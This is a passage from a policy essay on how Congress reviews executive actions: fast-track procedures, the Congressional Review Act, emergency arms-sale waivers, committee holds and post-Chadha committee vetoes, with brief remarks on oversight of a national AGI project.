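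The approval requirement may still have made revival harder. Under the old procedure, members could let an unpopular merger take effect without voting for it, whereas now they would have to vote for it. A President might therefore try less hard to get the authority back. But that is a guess about motives, and the requests from Reagan, Bush and Obama suggest that the effect was modest. Distrust of the executive and the risk of giving up too much control explain more of Congress's reluctance to revive the authority.

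Some reorganization continued even though Congress withheld the authority. Agency heads can rearrange their own agencies as far as other laws permit, and the President can reassign functions that Congress has given him. While the 2025 bill was waiting for a vote, Trump was already reorganizing and shrinking the executive branch by administrative action. Refusing to approve a plan submitted under the reorganization statute would not alone block changes he had the power to make under other laws.

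## Fast-track rules and the Congressional Review Act

Approval and disapproval procedures both depend on Congress voting in time, but most bills and resolutions never get a vote. Congress therefore often adds fast-track rules to the statute that creates a review period. These rules remove some of the usual ways of blocking a measure, though either house can drop them without the other's consent.

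### How an ordinary measure dies

A new measure normally goes to a committee, which can kill it by doing nothing. The House can take a bill away from a committee, but the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* describes the method as so difficult that members use it only as a last resort. Senators can bypass a committee more easily, because they can usually offer the text of a stalled bill as an amendment to another bill.

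If the committee does report the measure, the majority party's leaders still decide whether it reaches the floor. In the House, they work through the Rules Committee, which proposes the terms of debate for each important bill. In the Senate, other members leave scheduling to the majority leader, and a minority can then filibuster the measure because ending debate takes 60 votes. The measure can also fail if the two houses amend it differently and never agree on one text.

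A complete set of fast-track rules deals with each of these problems:

| Obstacle | Fast-track element |
|---|---|
| Members add other subjects or argue over what qualifies | The statute fixes the text of the resolution |
| The committee does nothing | After a deadline, the measure leaves the committee automatically or on a motion that members can force to a vote |
| Leaders do not schedule it | Any member can make a privileged motion to take it up, which has priority over other business |
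| Opponents filibuster | A time limit on debate |
| Amendments change or delay it | No amendments |
| The two houses pass separate measures | The second house takes its final vote on the measure the first house passed |

The Trade Act of 1974, for example, fixes the wording of a resolution approving normal trade treatment for a country's products, leaving blanks only for the country's name and a date. The act also sets an unusually strict procedure for bills that carry out trade agreements. Each house must take a final vote within 15 days of session after its committee reports the bill or loses control of it.

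Leaving out one fast-track rule can defeat the purpose of the others. In the 1997–98 Congress, two trade bills limited debate and banned amendments for certain resolutions, but only if the responsible committee chose to report them. The Congressional Research Service thought the committees had probably done this so that they could still block resolutions they disliked.

Even a complete set of fast-track rules does not guarantee that either house will debate a measure or pass it. Members can vote down the motion to take it up, but they have to do so in public, and a vote against considering a resolution looks much like a vote against the resolution itself.

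Fast-track rules help the President under an approval procedure and his opponents under a disapproval procedure. Automatic discharge and privileged motions matter most to his opponents, because committee chairs and leaders from the President's party are the most likely to keep a resolution of disapproval from reaching a vote. Because Congress cannot amend the bills that carry out trade agreements, the Trade Act requires the administration to consult the committees while drafting those bills.

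### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

Congress applied a disapproval procedure to most federal regulations in the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) and its longer guide, also called *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021), explain the steps:

1. An agency must send a new rule to both houses and to the GAO, Congress's audit office, before the rule can take effect. A "major" rule, which includes any with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, generally has to wait at least 60 days.
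2. Members have 60 days of continuous session to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The act fixes its text, which can reject only one rule and must reject all of it.
3. Twenty calendar days after Congress has received the rule and the government has published it, 30 senators can take the resolution out of committee by signing a petition. The Senate does not vote on the petition.
4. Any senator can then move to take up the resolution, and the Senate votes on that motion without debate. If the motion passes, senators have up to ten hours to debate the resolution and cannot amend it. A simple majority passes it, but the Senate must act within 60 of its own session days to use these rules.
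5. If the House has already passed its own version, the Senate takes its final vote on that one, so both houses pass the same text.
6. The President signs or vetoes the resolution.

A minority of thirty senators can use the petition in the third step to get a resolution out of a hostile committee, and any senator can then force a public vote on whether to consider it.

Members of the House have no such power. The act does not speed up the House's first consideration of a resolution, so majority leaders can leave it off the schedule. The law on arms sales has a similar gap. If the Senate passes a resolution first, the resolution stays at the Speaker's desk. Supporters cannot use a discharge petition to bring it to the floor, because it is not in committee. They need a matching House resolution in committee, which they can try to discharge instead.

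The act also prevents an agency from escaping review by sending a rule just before Congress leaves. If Congress ends its annual session within 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days of receiving a rule, the review periods restart in each chamber on the fifteenth day it meets in the next session. To find the cutoff, the Congressional Research Service counts back 60 days in each chamber from the end of the session and takes the earlier date. It estimated a cutoff of August 19 for the 2025 session in *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional Review Act "Lookback" Period*. After an election, a new President and Congress can use this carryover to reject several months of the previous administration's rules.

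The law treats a disapproved rule as if it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. This makes disapproval stronger than an ordinary repeal, at least formally.

But the act does not define "substantially the same". By 2021 the Labor Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had each reissued a disapproved rule that a statute required them to make, arguing that the new version was different enough. Courts may be unable to settle such disputes, because the act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts that have examined this clause read it broadly, but it is still uncertain whether it protects a reissued rule. In practice, the ban may depend mainly on agencies' caution.

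The act would be of little use against a national AGI project. It does not cover actions by the President, orders that decide a particular case, or rules that apply only to a named party. A President's order to deploy an AGI would fall outside it, and an agency's decision about one system probably would too.

### The record

Congress had used the act to overturn 43 rules by October 2026. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's count with the 17 vetoes through December 2025 listed in Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. It omits Congresses with neither an overturned rule nor a veto.

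| Congress | President | Rules overturned | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| 2015–16 | Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| 2017–18 | Donald Trump | 16 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | Donald Trump | 0 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | Joe Biden | 3 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | Joe Biden | 0 | 11 |
| 2025–26 | Donald Trump | 23 | 0 (through 2025) |

Every successful disapproval came in the first Congress of a President who had just taken over from the other party. Later in a President's term, Congress passed resolutions mainly against his own administration's rules, and he vetoed them. None of the 17 vetoed resolutions became law. The act has therefore mostly let a new President and a friendly Congress overturn a predecessor's rules, and has hardly constrained the President in office.

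Trump has signed 39 of the 43 resolutions. He signed 22 in 2025, more than all presidents had signed in all earlier years combined (Ballotpedia 2025). Some of these overturned federal land management plans, which Congress had not previously tried to overturn this way. By October 2026, only one more resolution had been added, against another Bureau of Land Management action. It became law on April 27, according to the bill tracker Legilist.

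The possibility of disapproval affects what agencies do, and the clearest evidence concerns when they issue rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) found that most of the actions Congress rejected that year were environmental. It credits the White House office that reviews regulations with limiting the losses by managing when rules came out under Biden. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, had run that office, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The incentive is still clear, because an agency that finishes a rule before the carryover period begins protects it from disapproval under the next President. The article also criticizes lawsuits that pushed agencies to issue rules late in Biden's term, when those rules were most vulnerable to disapproval.

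### California's emission waivers

The act's fast-track procedures apply only to "rules", and agencies have a reason not to submit an action they want to protect. Congress got around this by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether an action was a rule that the agency should have submitted. If the GAO concluded that it was, the Senate treated publication of that opinion as the start of the review period. In 2018 this allowed Congress to overturn a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans.

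Reynolds, in *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act*, notes that the GAO issued eight such opinions in the act's first ten years and 13 in 2023 alone. One of those 13 concerned California. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of three faults with the state's standards. Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked whether a decision to restore one of these waivers was a rule. The GAO said it was an order, because it gave one state permission to do a particular thing. Even if the decision had been a rule, the act would have excluded it because it applied only to California.

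In February 2025, Trump's EPA sent Congress three more waiver decisions from the Biden years and labeled them rules. One would have let California ban the sale of most new gasoline cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks and heavy engines. In the notices, the EPA had written that the Congressional Review Act did not apply to the decisions. According to the GAO's *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025), the EPA never explained why it changed its position.

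Three Democratic senators asked the GAO for its view, and it replied on March 6 that its earlier reasoning still applied. It added that two of the notices, including the one about cars, only announced decisions that the EPA had set out in separate documents, which the agency had not sent to Congress. A resolution against one of these notices might therefore leave the waiver itself in place.

The White House budget office objected to the GAO's involvement. Its *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025) quoted a former GAO general counsel, who had told the Senate that the act gave the GAO no power "to decide what a rule is". That is correct. The GAO's role grew out of Senate practice and is not in the act's text. But the GAO had the better argument about the waivers, because permission for one state is hard to describe as a general rule.

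The Senate's parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on its procedures, agreed with the GAO. The House passed all three resolutions anyway on April 30 and May 1. Without the fast-track rules, the resolutions would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

On May 21, Majority Leader John Thune got around the advice. During debate on an unrelated resolution about hydrogen, he raised two points of order, which are claims that the Senate is not following its rules. In the first, he asked the Senate to agree that members could raise points of order under the act. In the second, he asked it to agree that a resolution qualified for fast-track treatment if it met the act's formal requirements or if the GAO had found that the agency's action was a rule. Capito, who was presiding, put both questions to a vote rather than rule on them herself and risk openly overruling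 the parliamentarian. Thune won each vote 51 to 46.

Senators disagreed about what they had done. Axios' *Senate nixes California car-emission rules after procedural spat* (2025) reports that Thune told the Senate the action had "nothing to do with the legislative filibuster", and that Republicans described the dispute as one with the GAO. Padilla (2025), in *Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA*, told fellow Democrats that the majority had in effect repealed part of a statute by itself. The act says that members waive "all points of order" against a disapproval resolution. Reynolds is more forgiving on this point, because another clause mentions appeals from rulings, which suggests that some points of order are possible. Padilla is more convincing on the second vote, because the Senate adopted the opposite of the parliamentarian's answer.

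The Senate then voted 51 to 44 to overturn the car waiver (WBHM, *Senate overrules parliamentarian and votes to undo California EV rule*) before passing the other two resolutions. Trump signed all three in June.

Under the new precedent, an agency can make almost anything eligible for a fast-track vote by submitting it as a rule. Padilla warned that this could reach back to any agency action since 1996. The total has stayed small so far, at 23 for this Congress by October 2026, including the three waivers. The change does not help Congress resist a sitting President, because his agencies will submit old decisions he wants to cancel, not new ones he wants to keep. Congress still has to ask the GAO about the new ones.

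### How the House stopped the clock

A simple majority of one house could change how the act worked, because fast-track rules are rules of procedure even when Congress puts them in a statute, and the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. The Congressional Research Service explains that either house can waive, change or ignore fast-track rules as freely as its standing rules, and that putting them in a statute does not make them easier to enforce in court. The House can set them aside by adopting a resolution from its Rules Committee.

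The default, meaning whether the executive may act if Congress does nothing, is much more secure than the fast-track rules because it is set by law and only another law can change it. This gives approval procedures a further advantage for Congress. If House leaders suspend the fast-track rules, the President's proposal stays blocked under an approval procedure, but under a disapproval procedure his decision stands and members never have to vote on it.

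House leaders used this power to protect Trump's emergency tariffs. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the floor vote must come three days later (Roll Call, *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems*, 2025). The minority party can use these deadlines to force a vote that the majority's leaders do not want.

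On March 11, 2025, the House adopted *H. Res. 211* (2025), which set the terms of debate for a government funding bill, a bill on unemployment fraud and a resolution under the Congressional Review Act. A section at the end provided that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for any resolution ending the emergency that Trump had declared on February 1 and used to impose tariffs on Canada. As a result, the committee's 15 days to act on such a resolution could not run out.

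In April the House did the same for the emergency behind Trump's worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs, this time until the end of September, and in September it extended the freeze to the end of January 2026 (Reason, *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump*, 2026). Representative Kevin Kiley, a Republican who opposed the extension, later said that his party's leaders had first set March 31 as the end date. He implied that they chose the earlier date to win over other objectors (Congressional Record, *Legislative Calendar Days*, 2026).

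The Senate had kept its own procedure and passed a resolution against the Canadian tariffs in April 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the measure did not advance because the House had disabled its rules for considering such resolutions.

On February 10, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson asked the House to stop counting days again, through July 31. He argued that the tariffs had been good for the country. Representative Tom McClintock, a Republican and self-described tariff skeptic, supported the freeze because he wanted to wait for the Supreme Court's decision. Kiley, Thomas Massie and Don Bacon voted against it with all the Democrats, and it failed 214 to 217. Massie complained that the resolution "literally says a day is not a day", according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). Kiley normally voted for such procedural resolutions,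 but he objected to using one to remove a power that the law gave to members.

The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) names six Republicans who supported the resolution and one Democrat who opposed it. Three of the six, Dan Newhouse, Brian Fitzpatrick and Jeff Hurd, had not voted against the freeze the night before.

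These two votes suggest that the freeze can make a difference, even though a majority willing to adopt it could also vote the resolution down. Some members would go along with their leaders on procedure but would not vote for the tariffs themselves. If Johnson had won on February 10, the House would have gone months without voting on a resolution that most of its members were ready to pass.

The vote was well short of the majority needed to override a veto, and Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026) called it largely symbolic. Forced votes can sometimes help end an emergency. Kiley recalled that Biden at first opposed a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency, but signed it because it had so much support from both parties. Trump showed no sign of changing his position on Canada. The resolution went to the Senate, but later that month the Supreme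 Court ruled that the emergency powers law did not authorize tariffs.

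## Arms sales: fifty years of disapproval votes

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, but none has blocked a sale. Congress passed the first version of the law in 1974, when it was worried about the rapid growth of American arms exports. It required the President to report any government sale worth $25 million or more and gave the two houses 20 days to stop the sale by concurrent resolution, unless he certified that an emergency required it. In 1976 Congress extended the period to 30 days and renamed the statute the Arms Export Control Act. Members have since used the act as a model for bills on AI chip exports.

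### From notice to vote

The act covers sales by the US government and commercial sales by American companies, which need an export license from the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives these thresholds for notifying Congress:

| Buyer | Notice | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services | Design and construction (government sales only) |
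|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | 15 calendar days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| All other countries | 30 calendar days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million |

The $14 million and $50 million thresholds date from 1981, so inflation has brought smaller sales under review. Giroti (2025) points out in *Made in the U.S.A* that an administration can still avoid notifying Congress by splitting a controversial sale into smaller packages. She cites a 2020 government audit that found the State Department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since January 2017 that were too small to report. Together they were worth more than $11 billion.

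The review period for arms sales keeps running during a congressional recess, unlike the period for nuclear agreements. If Congress does nothing before the period ends, the government can sign the sale or issue the license.

The Senate's rules make it easy to force a vote. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten calendar days to report a resolution of disapproval, or five for government sales to the close allies in the table. After that, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it out of committee. Senators can debate this motion for at most one hour and the resolution for at most ten, and they cannot amend the resolution. One senator can therefore force a vote, which takes thirty signatures under the Congressional Review Act.

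The House has no such rule. A resolution has priority on the floor if the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it, but the act gives members no way to take it from a committee that refuses. Even if the committee did report it, the majority would probably set its own terms of debate through the Rules Committee.

Congress can also stop a sale by ordinary legislation at any time until delivery, which may be years away. But canceling a signed contract can offend the buyer and leave the United States owing money.

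### The record from 1974 to 1986

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counted 298 resolutions of disapproval from 1974 to December 2024, of which 171 were concurrent and 127 were joint. Members have introduced more since then, including four in the House in March 2025 against weapons sales to Israel, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislation to Block Offensive Weapons Sales to Israel* (Rep. Jayapal's office, 2025).

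The total makes Congress look more active than it was. On September 7, 1976, senators introduced about sixty of the resolutions, against sales to countries including Norway and Iran, and targeted some sales twice. Only three of the 171 concurrent resolutions left committee, and only one got a vote in both houses.

In 1981 Ronald Reagan planned to sell Saudi Arabia airborne radar planes, known as AWACS, along with missiles and other equipment. This was before *Chadha*, so the two houses could have stopped the sale without Reagan's agreement. The House passed a resolution disapproving the sale by 301 to 111. Reagan made written commitments to Congress about the sale, and the Senate then defeated the resolution 48 to 52. In 1985 Congress passed a law that barred delivery of the planes until the President certified that those commitments had been met.

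Only one joint resolution under the Arms Export Control Act has become law. In 1985 it led Reagan to postpone a major sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. The Congressional Research Service does not count this as blocking a sale, since it only delayed one. In February 1986 Congress brought the act into line with *Chadha* by requiring a joint resolution, instead of a concurrent resolution, to block a sale.

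Reagan tested the new rule within three months. In April he proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile. The Senate and House voted to block the sale, 73 to 22 and 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21, but in a letter that day he told the Senate majority leader that he would drop the Stingers. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of two-thirds, and the other missiles went to Saudi Arabia.

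This is the closest Congress has come to blocking a sale by joint resolution. Only 22 senators had supported Reagan in the first vote and he needed 34 to sustain his veto, so he gave up the most controversial weapons to win the other 12. He did not need a majority in either house.

### The emergency of May 2019

By 2019 many members of Congress wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of its air campaign in Yemen. In August 2018 an American-made bomb had killed 25 boys on a bus in Yemen. On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo told Congress that tensions with Iran had created an emergency. He directed his department to complete 22 pending transfers, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan immediately, without the usual review.

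Giroti cites reporting that many of these transfers had no clear connection to the emergency. One moved bombs from the UAE to Jordan, and others set up manufacturing that would take years to produce anything.

The waiver ended the waiting period, but Congress could still pass a law against the transfers. On June 20, the Republican-controlled Senate passed resolutions against all 22, two of them separately, each by 53 to 45, and the other twenty together by 51 to 45. The two separate resolutions concerned Paveway guided bombs, including an agreement to make parts for them in Saudi Arabia.

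On July 17 the Democratic-controlled House passed three of the 22 resolutions, the two on Paveway bombs and one on bombs and missile support for the UAE, each with 237 or 238 votes in favor and 190 against. President Trump vetoed all three on July 24. Five days later the Senate voted 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41 to override, 11 or 12 votes short each time. Many senators were absent, but even the 53 who had supported the Paveway resolutions in June would not have been enough.

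*Chadha* was only part of the reason Congress lost. Under the 1974 law, a concurrent resolution could not stop a sale if the President certified an emergency. Even if the Supreme Court had upheld the legislative veto, Pompeo's emergency declaration could still have let the transfers go ahead, provided Congress had kept that exception.

### How the waiver became routine

To use the emergency waiver, the President states in his notice to Congress that an emergency requires the sale immediately "in the national security interests of the United States". In practice, Secretaries of State have made this finding. The notice must describe the emergency and include a detailed justification, but the act does not define "emergency". Giroti adds that courts do not review the justification.

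She counts three uses before 2019, for North Yemen in 1979 and for Saudi Arabia in 1984 and 1990. The Congressional Research Service also lists Israel and Kuwait among the earlier buyers. The table combines the Service's list of waivers from 2019 to March 2026 with the May sales reported in Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026).

| Date | Buyer | What the waiver covered |
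|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, including guided bombs |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023, twice | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for air defense missiles; three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs |
| March 19, 2026 | UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Air defenses, missiles, aircraft munitions and support |
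| May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE | Guided rockets and air defenses |

The emergencies were not equally convincing. Ukraine was fighting an invasion in 2022 and 2024. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited no specific emergency when he announced the February 2025 waiver, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Dawn's *Amid Gaza truce concerns, US plans emergency $3bn Israel arms deals* reported that the Pentagon expected to start delivering bombs in 2026. Giroti found that the official notice for another package in the same waiver, worth about $676 million, put the first deliveries in 2028. Israel already had the shorter 15-day review, so a normal notice would hardly have delayed deliveries three years away.

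The March 2026 sales came during a war, and Rubio said that Iran was attacking the buyers, but Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reported that many of the weapons did not exist yet. The magazine put the March 19 sales to the Gulf states and Jordan at $16.5 billion or more. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* gave a total of more than $23 billion in 11 packages, some already under review and others that the administration had never formally submitted. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he supported the buyers' right to defend themselves but accused the administration of "contempt" for Congress's oversight, according to his office's *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (2026).

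Another law lets the President waive the arms export rules if he finds that a sale is vital to national security, but only for up to $750 million in cash sales a year and $500 million to any one country. The emergency waiver has no such limit. If Congress put the same emergency waiver in a law on a national AGI project, a President could probably cite almost any advance by a foreign rival to justify using it.

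### Votes after the sale

Senators can still force a vote after a waiver. On April 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders forced votes on two sales to Israel that Rubio had exempted from review. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), one resolution would have blocked the sale of $295 million worth of bulldozers, and the other would have blocked the sale of 12,000 bombs worth $151.8 million. Rubio had approved the bulldozer sale more than 13 months before the vote.

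The Senate refused to take the resolutions out of committee, by 40 to 59 on the bulldozers and 36 to 63 on the bombs (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026). No Republican supported either one (AP, *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel*, 2026). But support among Democrats was growing quickly. Only 27 had voted to block sales in July 2025 (Responsible Statecraft, *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel*).

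On September 29 the Senate came closer to passing a milder measure requesting information from the administration on Israel's human rights practices. The motion to take it out of committee failed 47 to 51 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026).

The Democratic majorities elected in November may be able to pass resolutions of disapproval in 2027, and Democrats will control the House committee that could otherwise block them. But Trump could veto the resolutions, and an override would need many Republican votes.

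### Informal review and committee holds

For decades, the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees had more influence before the formal notice of a sale than Congress had after it. In a February 1976 letter, the Defense Department promised to give Congress early, classified notice of major sales. The State Department, which has called this process "tiered review" since 2012, tells the two committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.

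The chair or senior minority member of either committee could then object, which officials called placing a hold. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department generally did not send the formal notice while a hold was in place, although no law prevented it. Each of these four members could therefore delay a sale indefinitely. A statute giving one member that power would plainly be unconstitutional after *Chadha*, but a hold worked only because the executive chose to honor it.

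Holds worked largely because they were private. Members could ask questions and demand changes before the administration had publicly committed itself. The buyer avoided a congressional debate about its conduct, and the administration avoided an embarrassing vote, which was useful even if it expected to win.

Under Joe Biden, Meeks and Senator Ben Cardin held up for months a sale to Israel of 50 F-15 fighters worth more than $18 billion. They gave way after heavy pressure from the administration, according to Dawn. Cardin's committee said consultations had resolved his concerns. The hold lasted far longer than the 15-day formal review period for Israel and did not require a vote.

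The second Trump administration stopped waiting for consent. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes two cases from the first half of 2025. In February the administration went ahead with weapons for Israel despite a hold over their likely use in Gaza. It later overrode Meeks's hold on transfers to the UAE, which was accused of arming one side in Sudan's civil war. The administration could override a hold just by sending Congress the formal notice. The emergency waiver let it skip the formal review as well.

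Meeks had no legal remedy in either case. He could still support a resolution of disapproval, but Republicans controlled his committee and the House.

### Whether review still changes sales

The Congressional Research Service says that congressional opposition has changed the timing and contents of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. On this view, presidents adjust sales to what Congress will accept, as they probably did with reorganization plans. Giroti acknowledges the argument and gives the Stinger missiles as an example, but thinks the executive has since found ways to avoid review altogether.

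The evidence of influence is strongest for 1981 to 1986. Reagan made written commitments, accepted a delay and dropped the Stingers. In the two Saudi cases he also came close to losing a vote that would have bound him, and Congress has not come as close since.

A more recent example is the proposed sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan in 2016. Senators who opposed it failed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote. But members also objected to using American military aid to pay for the planes, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer in time and the sale lapsed. Congress stopped the sale mainly through its control of funding rather than through the disapproval procedure.

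In 2019 majorities in both houses voted against three of the transfers, and the Congressional Research Service records no concession like Reagan's. Trump evidently did not fear an override, so he had no need to bargain with the senators who voted against him.

The claim that Congress has quietly dissuaded presidents may well be true, but it is hard to test. The F-15 case is better evidence because two members delayed a very large sale for months, though the delay depended heavily on the administration's willingness to wait. Since 2025, review has given Congress little control over sales that the President is determined to make, although senators can still make their colleagues vote on the record.

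### Giroti's case for requiring approval

Giroti proposes an approval procedure for the riskiest sales. In 1986, then-Senator Biden introduced a bill with a similar procedure. It covered only "controversial" sales, which it defined by price and buyer. He argued that Congress needed at least this much to regain the control it had before *Chadha*.

In 2021, Senator Chris Murphy's National Security Powers Act and Representative James McGovern's National Security Reforms and Accountability Act revived the idea. Both bills would require congressional approval for sales above a set price to countries other than NATO members and a list of close partners. McGovern's bill set the threshold at $14 million for training and for weapons such as tanks, aircraft and air-to-ground bombs.

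Giroti expects administrations to consult Congress earlier if they need its votes. She writes that stopping a sale would take a simple majority instead of two-thirds of each house, though in fact a majority of either house would be enough.

The proposal has a sound constitutional basis. Giroti points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the President's authority over arms exports comes mostly from statute. Congress can therefore decline to delegate the power to make certain sales.

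Critics object that Congress is too busy and too divided to vote on arms sales, and that foreign policy needs speed and discretion. A coalition of advocacy groups estimated that Murphy's bill would require votes on about 60 cases a year, many of which Congress could combine. That is manageable, but members who objected to one sale in a combined vote would have to reject the whole package to stop it, and some would let the sale through to protect the others.

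John Ramming Chappell, a lawyer who supports the proposal, responds to the concern about speed by pointing out that Congress quickly approved weapons for Ukraine. This is a fair reply for a popular cause, but the example shows less about a sale that divides the parties. Giroti answers that a sale that cannot win a majority may be too controversial to make.

Her treatment of emergencies is less convincing. She relies on a clause in McGovern's bill that would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved an extension. That clause covers emergencies the President declares by proclamation, but an arms sale waiver requires only a statement in the notice to Congress. A government can also sign a contract in much less than 30 days. To make approval binding, Congress would have to limit the waiver itself, for instance by restricting it to weapons that can reach the buyer within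 weeks, or by capping its value as it has with the other waiver.

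## Committee vetoes that agencies still obey

For decades the State Department respected committee holds on arms sales, although no law obliged it to. Committees have similar influence over much of the government's ordinary spending, where Congress often requires their consent through statutory clauses that are invalid under *Chadha*. Fisher counted more than 200 new legislative vetoes between the ruling and October 1992. The Congressional Research Service put the total above 400 in 2005, and Fisher later counted nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013.

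That last figure probably overstates the number of different clauses. The Congressional Research Service points out that it appears to include provisions that Congress re-enacts in appropriations each year, so a clause repeated for thirty years could count thirty times. But Congress clearly kept writing such clauses, and one spending law for fiscal year 2002 contained 20. Some members may have hoped to give the courts a reason to reconsider *Chadha*. A simpler explanation is that the clauses are useful because agencies usually comply.

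### What the clauses require

Committees hold most of these vetoes, since Congress has largely given up the one-house and two-house forms. Berry argues in *The Modern Legislative Veto* that Congress deliberately reshaped the device after 1983 to give more power to the appropriations committees, which write the annual spending bills. A typical clause bars an agency from moving money to a new purpose until those committees approve.

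| Fiscal year | What needs approval | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Internal Revenue Service transfers above 4 percent of an appropriation | Appropriations Committees |
| 1992 | Spending more than $5,000 to redecorate a presidential appointee's office | Appropriations Committees |
| 1992 | Use of certain federal building funds | The House and Senate public works committees |
| 2002 | The spending plan for a customs computer system | Appropriations Committees |
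| 2026 | Certain charges for a working capital fund | Appropriations Committees |

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 forbids certain working capital fund charges unless the House and Senate Appropriations Committees approve them. A working capital fund pays for services that several offices share, such as computing, and the offices pay charges into it. A Senate bill for the same year, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, contains the usual wording for transfers. It would let agencies move money for reviewing foreign investments "upon the prior approval of the Committees on Appropriations".

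Congress can use the same wording to control policy. A House bill on Congress.wiki would forbid spending on a free public tax-filing service without the prior approval of four committees.

### Why an agency asks first

Congress often appropriates money in lump sums and explains in committee reports how it expects the agency to divide them. Because those explanations are not law, an agency can often "reprogram" money, meaning shift it within one account, without breaking any statute. A "transfer" from one account to another needs authority from Congress. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review how an agency divided a lump sum, but observed that an agency's ignoring Congress's expectations "may expose it to grave political consequences".

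Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, describes the consequences for an agency that ignores a committee. The same committee will write the agency's budget the next year. It can cut the program in question or another that the administration values, reserve money for its own priorities, or turn an informal expectation into a legal restriction.

The agency and the committee both gain from cooperating. The agency can adjust its spending when costs or plans change, and the committee hears about the changes and can stop those it dislikes. If the agency insists on its rights under *Chadha*, the committee can take away that flexibility, and each adjustment then needs a new law. The committee loses too, because it must get minor budget changes through both houses or let a program it supports run into trouble.

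The annual budget cycle favors the committee. Courts and the GAO presume that a clause in an appropriations act lasts only for that fiscal year, so authority to transfer money normally lapses unless Congress renews it. Either house can refuse to renew it, and the President cannot veto a refusal. The lapse works like the expiry dates that Burger recommended in *Chadha*, except that it recurs every year.

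An official fears the committee more the longer he expects to deal with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency would gain 10 points once by ignoring an objection but lose 4 points of flexibility in every later year. An official who expects to stay three more years would lose 12 points, so he would do better to comply. An appointee who plans to leave after two years would lose only 8, so he would still gain by ignoring the objection. Fisher draws a similar contrast between agencies, which have to work with their committees every year, and presidents and their lawyers, who can risk a confrontation.

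The Pentagon made the exchange routine. Under its rules of August 2000, it wrote to the relevant committees (Appropriations, Armed Services or Intelligence) for approval of certain shifts of funds. It waited until all of them had approved and then moved only "the lowest of the approvals received", so the committee that approved the least set the amount. The department could appeal to a committee that refused.

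### NASA, foreign aid and the Contras

NASA's experience in 1984 shows what an agency stands to lose. For about four years Congress had capped spending on individual NASA programs by law, usually at the level the President had requested. NASA could exceed a cap if the Appropriations Committees agreed. In July, Ronald Reagan signed a spending bill that covered NASA but objected to seven provisions requiring committee approval. He said he would carry them out "in a manner consistent with the Chadha decision", which implied that agencies would notify the committees and then act with or without their approval.

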